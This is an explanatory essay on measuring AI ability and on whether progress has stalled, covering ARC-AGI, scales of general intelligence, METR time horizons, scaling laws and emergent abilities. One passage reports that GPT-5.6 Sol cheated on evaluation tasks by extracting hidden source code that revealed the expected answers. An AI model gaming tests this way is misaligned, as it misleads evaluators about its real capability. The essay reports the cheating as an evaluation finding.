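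The games are still a limited test. Anyone can play some of them online, so developers can train models on many similar ones. They are also closed worlds where the same action in the same situation always has the same result, unlike in a hospital ward or a family argument. The foundation behind the tests, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and says a near-perfect score doesn't prove that a system has it. Chollet suggested in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, ARC-AGI-3 is evidence of a stall only if its successor exposes another large gap.

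### Scaling alone and AI as a whole

The ARC results are strong evidence against the claim that AI as a whole has stalled, but much weaker evidence about scaling alone. Astra's score depended on reinforcement learning and on software that let it retain its reasoning, and nobody has shown that a larger model with only more pre-training would have done as well. A sceptic who said in 2024 that pre-training would need other methods alongside it can still claim to have been right, but the claim that no such methods would work is now much harder to defend.

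Marcus made more specific predictions in 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a bet on what AI would be unable to do by 2029. Marcus would lose if AI passed three of five tests: following a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and translating any published proof into a form a computer can check.

Models can already discuss films and novels at length, though Marcus asked for reliable understanding. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI-assisted conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, which is impressive but started from working code. The proof test looks closest to being met. Zvi reports in his late November 2026 newsletter, *AI #196*, that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime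 numbers, and that Claude later cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Translating any proof in the literature is a different task, but proving the Riemann hypothesis would have seemed far harder in 2022. Models cannot yet pass the kitchen test. Marcus still disputed in September 2026 that Astra was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper *Expansión*.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* asked in 2025 why no language model had produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field. Language models have since produced several in mathematics. The author put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than one in a thousand, partly because of this apparent failure, and that confidence now looks much harder to justify.

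The new proofs fit a narrower claim by Belova and colleagues, who think language models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and programming, where people have already worked out precise concepts and rules. They propose building many small expert models, each with an explicit map of its field, and a general model that passes each question to the right experts. They argue that these models together could approach the breadth of AGI and outperform a single giant model. So although they object to scaling, they are proposing another way to reach very high ability.

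Slow progress needn't mean a stall either. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for AI that can automate all work, but he puts a probability of about 20% on AI that is more competent than any human expert before 2029. He expects AI by the end of 2027 to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

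## The case that no single level would describe the result

Some researchers doubt that there is a single scale on which general AI could be ranked as below, near or above human level. They expect it to be far better than people at some kinds of thinking and far worse at others, with no neutral way to combine these into one level.

### Savant systems and strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider calls an AI a "savant system" if it exceeds people in at least one ability and falls short of ordinary adults in others. She puts today's chatbots in this category because they far surpass people in some skills but have struggled with basic tasks such as counting. To make such a system match a normal person, developers would have to make it worse at some things as well as better at others. Schneider warns that superintelligence could take people by surprise if they expect AI to act just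 like a human first.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) build on her idea in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals by using information, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They think any single score would be arbitrary, because there are very many possible goals and no neutral way to weight them. A system that scores 3.56 under one scheme might score very differently under another that is equally plausible. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern.

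This affects what one can infer from a mistake. An adult who mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle would probably have something seriously wrong with them. Image-recognition systems can make errors like this when someone alters a picture so slightly that people see no difference, and some critics have concluded that the systems understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study which found that the systems responded consistently to features of the pictures that people can't see. They compare these errors to optical illusions, which fool healthy people without casting doubt on their general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI is capable overall, because the other abilities that may go along with such scores in people need not do so in machines.

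The case against a single scale is strong when AI and people are each better at some tasks. If a system writes better proofs than a person but gives worse advice about a family quarrel, which of them is more intelligent depends on how much each task counts. But if a system outperformed everyone at everything, it would be above human level however the tasks were weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI and human brains have different designs, but this prediction doesn't follow from their argument about scales.

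Human abilities are uneven too. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) lists things that AI can do and unaided people apparently can't learn to do, such as estimating what someone's face looks like from their voice or recovering a password from the sound of typing. Majumdar regards "human level" as a social comparison and adds that people do well mainly on tasks their surroundings have adapted them to. He also proves that, under his definition, a system can lose its AGI status after a tiny change in the mix of tasks. Suppose AGI requires an average score of 90% and a system only just reaches it. If tasks it always fails replace 1% of the mix, its average falls to 89.1% and it no longer qualifies. The system would be almost as useful as before, which is a good reason to distrust a sharp threshold.

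### Three attempts at a scale

Morris and colleagues have tried to build a scale anyway. Its lowest level is "Emerging", and they define the other four by comparison with adults who have the relevant skill: "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile), "Expert" (the 90th), "Virtuoso" (the 99th) and "Superhuman" (better than everyone). A general system gets the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. This allows for an uneven profile, but the level doesn't show how uneven the profile is. A system that was world-class at a third of all tasks, average at another third and hopeless at the rest would be rated Competent.

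*A Definition of AGI* takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human test scores. The paper scores ten abilities out of 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
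| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score hides both very high and very low abilities. GPT-5 got the full 10 points for mathematics, and a system that solved problems no mathematician could solve would get the same 10, so the score can't show that AI is far above human level at anything. A system could also score 90 without being able to form lasting memories. The paper warns about this case, compares it to amnesia and recommends publishing the whole profile of scores. It also describes how developers use one ability to cover for another, for instance by giving a model a huge amount of text to read each time because it can't remember what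 it read yesterday.

Weighting every ability equally is also a choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a 90% score for speed adds nine points even if the system can't retain anything new. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more broadly that the list of abilities comes from psychological theory, but whoever designs the score chooses the weights and how to add up the results.

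Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries a different method of adding up. If a system's scores on n abilities are s₁ to sₙ, their generalised mean is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and as p becomes very negative, M(p) approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages M(p) over values of p from −1 to 1, which reduces GPT-5's score from 58% (he uses a slightly different total) to 24%.

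This penalizes weaknesses, but the result also depends on an arbitrary choice. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. That gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Counting its memory storage score as 1% instead would have given about 39%. A real improvement in memory storage from 0 to 30% would raise the ordinary average by three points and the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

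The Legg-Hutter score, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, doesn't mention people at all. Its formula is

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

where the sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate, V is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 more bits to describe counts for about a millionth as much. Genewein and colleagues call the theoretical agent with the highest possible score "Universal AI".

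The measure provides a single scale, but not a practical one. No program can work out K in general, so nobody can calculate a system's exact score. Any particular job in a hospital or a law firm takes a long program to describe and therefore has almost no weight, so a system could be useless at that job with hardly any effect on its score. Averages over all possible problems can also lead to odd conclusions. Few people would have hired an agent that combined the AI programs of 2020, but Yampolskiy argues that it would already have outperformed any individual on average.

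### The uneven results of 2026

Recent tests show how widely AI ability can differ between tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of task it can complete, based on how long skilled people need for the same task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, updated these measurements when METR published it in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

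The same update included tasks that call for more judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their performance at operating a computer is somewhere in between. Astra's score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 is high, but the test covers ordinary office software, while Astra can do programming tasks that would take an expert days.

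In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast within single projects. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

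The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. They started with ideas much like the authors' own, tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and gave up on them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Their AI reviewers often made the same criticisms as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software,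 it failed in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work, and they had already chosen their own approach to the question. Stronger models have come out since. METR found that newer models still design poor tests, which suggests the weakness in judgement hasn't gone away, though METR studied a different task.

Even on a single task, AI can be better or worse than people depending on the budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made much faster. METR estimated, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 on each further 1% improvement. It then looked for the break-even budget, below which a model is better value than people and above which it is worse. This ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the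 model. The best of these models might therefore seem better than an expert to someone with $1,000 to spend, but worse to someone with $10,000.

### Why a strong system can be hard to place

METR's measure compares AI with people more directly than most, so its difficulties are instructive. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR fits a curve to a model's results on many tasks. In simplified form, the odds of success on a task of length t are

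odds = (h / t)ᵇ

where h is the 50% time horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose, for illustration, that h is ten hours and b is 1. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is two and a half hours. A 99% chance means odds of 99 to one, and the 99% horizon is only six minutes. The ten-hour figure matters to someone who can check the result and try again, and the six-minute figure to someone who can't afford a mistake.

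In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin notes that progress looks much more modest at 80% success than at 50%. He thinks people can read too much into even the 80% figures, because many of the tasks are unrealistic. For example, a computer can score them all, and none involves working or competing with other agents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the trend with OpenAI's data on its own research work and finds that the 80% horizon there grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict.

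The length of a task is also only a rough guide to whether a model can do it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nearly all of METR's main tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer. Horizons there grew at similar rates but differed in length, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

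Strong models are also hard to measure, because a test can only locate a model's limit if it contains enough tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR's estimate for it was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then used.

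GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
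| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest figure is a little over a working day and the highest is more than six working weeks. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for an employer who needs the job done properly, but it may underestimate what the model could have done if it had tried to solve the task honestly. METR judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. The November update adds much longer tasks, which should help for a time, though METR has to estimate how long people would take on them.

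### Whether the weaknesses fill in

Defenders of a single scale can accept that AI is uneven but argue that its abilities tend to rise together. *A Definition of AGI* cites two 2024 studies that found that the abilities of many AI systems correlate strongly with the compute used in pre-training. If one common factor explains most of the differences between models' scores, a single number is enough to rank the models fairly well.

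However, ranking models against one another isn't the same as placing them relative to people. Suppose a single factor g determines every score exactly:

score on test j = aⱼ + bⱼ × g

A common factor is compatible with a very jagged profile, because the constants a and b differ from test to test, so models reach human level at different values of g. Models might pass people at programming when g is 3 and at planning research when g is 9. A model with g = 6 would then be better than people at programming and worse at planning research, even though g predicts both scores perfectly.

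If every b is positive and g keeps rising, AI eventually passes people on every test, which gives some reason to expect its weaknesses to disappear. The example below uses illustrative numbers for four abilities, with human level set at 100 for each, and assumes that all four improve by 10 points a year.

| Year | Programming | Writing | Operating a computer | Research judgement | Average | Minimum |
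|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 110 | 70 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| 1 | 160 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 3 | 180 | 140 | 100 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| 7 | 220 | 180 | 140 | 100 | 160 | 100 |

The system's average score reaches human level after one year, and its lowest score after seven. By then its average is 160 and its programming score is 220. So if AI improves evenly from an uneven start, the first system without serious weaknesses will be far above people at most things.

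The gap would be shorter if developers concentrated on the weakest ability, and they have good reason to when it prevents customers from using the others. If research judgement improved by 35 points a year instead of 10, it would reach 100 after two years, and operating a computer would then be the limiting ability until year three. If research judgement didn't improve at all, the lowest score would stay at 30 however high the average rose.

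Some weaknesses in AI systems have shrunk quickly, while others have persisted. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar games, rose from almost nothing to over 60% in six months. Seven of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero.

A remaining weakness in an AI matters less if something else can make up for it. If a research group chooses the questions itself and leaves the engineering to AI, the AI's poor judgement does little harm. A company that wants AI to run a whole project unsupervised needs every essential ability to be good enough, so the AI's weakest essential ability is a better guide than its average ability.

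## What scaling laws predict and what they leave open

A developer who could predict a model's abilities before training it could aim for any level, including human level. Developers use formulas called scaling laws to predict loss, the error that training reduces, from a model's size, data and compute. These predictions have often been accurate, but inferring a model's level of ability from its predicted loss is much less reliable.

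### Fitting the curve

To fit a scaling law, researchers train many small models of one design, varying the number of parameters and the amount of text. They plot each model's final loss against its size and data, find a curve that passes close to the points, and extend it to sizes they haven't tried. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did this with more than 400 transformers, which had from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the formula

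L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. (Nobody can be sure what comes after "My sister's name is".) The second term is a penalty for the model's limited size, and the third is a penalty for its limited data. A and B determine how large the penalties are, while a and b determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

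The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The first column of the table applies them to a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the other columns apply them to models with ten and a hundred times as many of both.

| | 70 billion parameters | 700 billion | 7 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion | 140 trillion |
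| Training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.045 |
| **Predicted loss** | **1.94** | **1.81** | **1.75** |

Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the distance to the floor of 1.69.

The first column describes a real model, Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues designed using their results. It had the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data. The largest training runs in one of their three methods used 3 × 10²¹ operations, so designing Chinchilla meant extrapolating to nearly 200 times as much compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

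### How far the constants can be trusted

Chinchilla succeeded partly because an earlier scaling law had misled developers about how to use their compute. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that developers with ten times as much compute train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the schedule for shrinking the adjustments to the weights during training. Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for every run and estimated the results of shorter training from losses partway through. Those losses were higher than they would have been with a schedule matched to the shorter training, which contributed to the group's conclusion that size should grow faster than text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 and Gopher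 trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, when about 20 would have given the lowest loss for the compute.

The newer formula also had errors. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph and found that the constants fitted them poorly. The program that chose the constants had stopped too early, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had worsened the fit. The original confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. The re-estimated constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

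With the new constants, the formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.89 for the one ten times larger. The original constants gave the larger model a loss of 1.81, slightly below the new floor of 1.82. Developers could therefore reach 1.81 with 6 × 10²⁵ operations under the original formula but could never reach it under the new one. The difference is within the margin of error for the floor, but it shows how poorly a few hundred small runs determine where improvement ends. The correction did support the practical advice. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, while theirs imply about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used.

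The curve may also bend. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best loss for a given amount of compute didn't follow a straight line on their logarithmic graph, so very small models gave different projections from larger ones, but they left this out of their formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) later tested the formula by fitting it to the lower-compute runs in the same data and predicting the higher-compute ones. The formula described the whole dataset well, but its predictions got worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs widened.

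### Human level is not on the graph

Even a perfect forecast of loss would not show how a model compares with people, because the formula does not relate loss to human ability. A loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.81 means about 16%.

To place human level on the graph, we would need to know the loss at which a model matches a beginner at some task and the loss at which it matches the best human. The table shows four invented pairs of these losses and where the models with losses of 1.94 and 1.81 would fall for each pair.

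| Loss needed to match a beginner | Loss needed to match the best human | Model at 1.94 | Model at 1.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 2.00 | Above the human range | Above |
| 1.90 | 1.85 | Below | Above |
| 1.90 | 1.75 | Below | Inside |
| 1.78 | 1.72 | Below | Below |

All four are compatible with the same scaling law and constants. The floor E is the loss of a perfect predictor, and people are far from perfect at guessing the next word, so E doesn't mark human level either.

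We also can't tell from the predicted losses whether progress is slowing in any way that matters. The second hundredfold increase in compute reduces the loss by only half as much as the first, but that smaller reduction could be what makes a model useful. Genewein and colleagues think no one can say definitively how ability will respond to more compute. If each new ability takes a constant multiple of the compute needed for the last, abilities will grow steadily while compute grows exponentially. If abilities instead grow in proportion to effective compute, they will grow exponentially too.

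### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI's researchers predicted the model's final loss on a private collection of computer code, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They based the prediction only on models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and it was very accurate.

OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in HumanEval. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training finished. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

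This is strong evidence that developers can sometimes forecast a practical skill across three orders of magnitude. But the method works only for problems that even the small models solve occasionally, since a score of zero provides no trend to extend. It therefore can't predict abilities that no small model has, which matter most for telling whether the next model will surpass people at something new.

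Another test showed a trend reversing. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out. OpenAI's earlier models did worse as they got larger. Someone extending that trend would have predicted a very poor score for GPT-4, but it did far better than any of the earlier models.

OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss, but it published no comparable forecast for the exams it used to compare the model with people. The loss forecast did not predict, for example, how much GPT-4 would improve on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 scored around the top 10% by OpenAI's estimate.

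### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Some researchers thought such jumps were common. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply at about 10²³, five times as much, so the threshold depended on the model's design as well as the task.

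In one test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did little better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, later succeeded without the changes they had proposed. A failure that seems to come from a model's design can therefore come from a lack of scale.

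Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a ten-step task is marked correct only when every step is right, a model that gets each step right with independent probability p passes with probability p¹⁰. In the illustration below, each new model's chance of getting a step right is 15 percentage points higher than the previous model's.

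| Success per step | Average steps correct out of 10 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 65% | 6.5 | 1% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

The middle column rises evenly, while the last column stays near zero and then climbs steeply. On a test of 100 tasks, the first model would probably complete none and the second only one or two, so they would look equally incapable.

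Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models that added and multiplied numbers. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring the whole answer to be right, the jumps became smooth improvements. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did slightly better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, depended on one of two all-or-nothing measures, which required either an exact match with the right answer or the correct choice among several options.

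Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on these tasks improves while scores are still flat, but they doubted that strict scoring explained everything. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) partly supports them. It used two smoother measures on MMLU and a similar Chinese test, including the probability a model gave to the right option. On both measures, performance still began to rise only once pretraining loss fell below a certain threshold.

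Chance can also affect whether progress looks sudden. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained on addition and then tested on longer numbers. Models of the same size that differed only in the random choices made at the start of training often split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. A researcher who trained one model per size could therefore see either a smooth curve or a jump, depending on luck. Developers of the largest models can rarely afford to repeat a training run to check how much their result depended on chance.

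The dispute over metrics matters less to an employer than to a forecaster. A company that needs a whole task done will find a model that gets each step right 95% of the time far more useful than one at 80%, however smooth the underlying improvement. A forecaster who knows the success rate per step can predict this change in usefulness. But much of the work people do, such as running a clinical trial, isn't already divided into clear steps as arithmetic is, so nobody has a smooth curve to extend for it.

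### How often task forecasts hold

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often a simple formula connects a model's loss to its scores on other tasks. They found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%) of 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. On the others, scores either fell with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to interpret or jumped suddenly.

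The trend could also depend on details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in both that study and another one. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other, which used a different number of answer choices and differed in other ways. The text used to measure loss also mattered. When researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to learn a question-answering task faster than models trained on another, but the order reversed when they measured loss on computer code.

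The 39% figure comes from existing studies with fairly small models and counts only tasks that fit a simple formula, so it isn't an estimate of how often a leading developer's forecasts succeed. Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods might make more tasks predictable. Still, many of the tasks were standard tests of reading and reasoning, so the failures aren't confined to trick questions.

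*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies one reason that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast. A model's choice depends on the probability it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, so forecasting the probability of the right option isn't enough to forecast the score. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 20% to 30%. It will choose correctly if the most likely wrong option stays at 25%, but not if that option rises to 35%.

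### Scaling reinforcement learning

Leading models now get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, which the formula for pre-training loss doesn't cover. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for an equivalent, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour.) Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers and tested it on 1,000 similar problems held back from training. They fitted an S-shaped curve,

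R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (H/C)ᵏ)

where R is the share of problems solved, R₀ is the starting share, M is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, H is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and k is the steepness of the curve. For their best method, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

The ceiling depended on the method. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better at small scale were worse at large scale. The table shows how this can happen, using two hypothetical methods that both start at 20%, with k = 1.

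| GPU-hours | Method X (ceiling 50%, halfway at 1,000) | Method Y (ceiling 60%, halfway at 4,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 28% |
| 4,000 | 44% | 40% |
| 16,000 | 48% | 52% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 58% |

A search that compared the two methods at 4,000 hours would choose X and end up with the weaker model. Khatri and colleagues suggest fitting the curve to each method's early results and choosing the method with the highest projected ceiling. But each ceiling applies only to one model and one set of training problems, and they found that a larger model could reach a higher ceiling.

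It is also hard to tell from early results whether there is a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler formula in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the results almost perfectly. Their forecasts were highly reliable for mathematics up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but varied more for coding and planning.

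Trends that fit equally well at one scale can give very different forecasts at a much larger one. If a straight line is drawn to match Method Y's curve at 4,000 hours, both give 47% at 8,000 hours, but at 400,000 hours the curve gives 60% and the line gives 86%. Ord's calculation of the compute needed for further reinforcement learning extends a steady trend over a millionfold increase in compute, far beyond the range in which anyone has tested such forecasts.

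Reinforcement learning may have no general scaling law. The model learns from its own attempts, so its training material changes as it improves, unlike the fixed text used in pre-training. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits curves for performance and for the best model and data sizes, but argues against the existence of scaling laws that hold for arbitrary environments. A developer with a good curve for mathematics would have to fit a new one for negotiating contracts, which would require a way to score the results.

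### Compute at answer time

A model's score also depends on how much compute it uses to answer. OpenAI's o1 scored four times as high on a mathematics competition when it used more compute per question. Its weights, and therefore its pre-training loss, stayed the same, so loss alone couldn't have predicted either score.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating answer-time compute as a single quantity, because a model can use it to continue one line of reasoning for longer, produce many complete answers and choose among them, or explore several partial solutions. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 5% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 10%, with the rest spread over many other answers. If it makes 50 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, so a system that can reliably check answers will usually succeed. If the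 system takes a vote instead, the common wrong answer will usually win, and more attempts make that more likely.

Longer reasoning doesn't always help. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two models with 32 billion parameters on 60 competition problems, with limits of 500 to 16,000 tokens per answer. With 500 tokens, they solved 28% and 25%. The gains from extra tokens shrank as the limit rose, and accuracy began to fall beyond 12,000 tokens. With only 60 problems, one more mistake lowers the score by 1.7 points, so the decline is less certain than the levelling off. The turning point varies between models, since the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 did well on a similar test with answers almost twice that long.

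Answer-time compute also affects how large a model should be. The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. But a smaller model takes less compute to run, so a developer can sample more answers from it with the same compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) includes the compute used for sampling and finds that it is better to train a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends. The model with the lowest loss for its training compute may therefore not solve the most problems.

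### A new design needs a new curve

A scaling law can keep its general form when the model design changes, even if its constants do not stay the same. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the Chinchilla formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to models that write by refining a whole passage over several rounds, instead of adding one token at a time. The exponents for the best model size and amount of data were similar, but for a given amount of compute the best model was smaller and trained on 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as the Chinchilla rule recommends. A developer who kept the old constants would have made the new kind of model too large, trained it on too little data, and might have blamed the design for the poor results.

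The constants in a scaling law can change even when the architecture doesn't. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that, for Gopher's compute budget, the best model size according to Hoffmann and colleagues' work is 40 billion parameters with one dataset and fitting method, and 73 billion with another.

The link between loss and ability may be more reliable than the scaling curve for loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models with the same pre-training loss had similar abilities despite differences in size and architecture, as long as they had trained on the same data. If this holds for large models, a developer could train a model with a new architecture and get a good idea of its abilities from its loss. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites experiments by Liu and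 colleagues in which models with nearly identical losses differed substantially on other tasks. Developers also change their data and their reinforcement learning between models, so they rarely meet the condition that the training data be the same.

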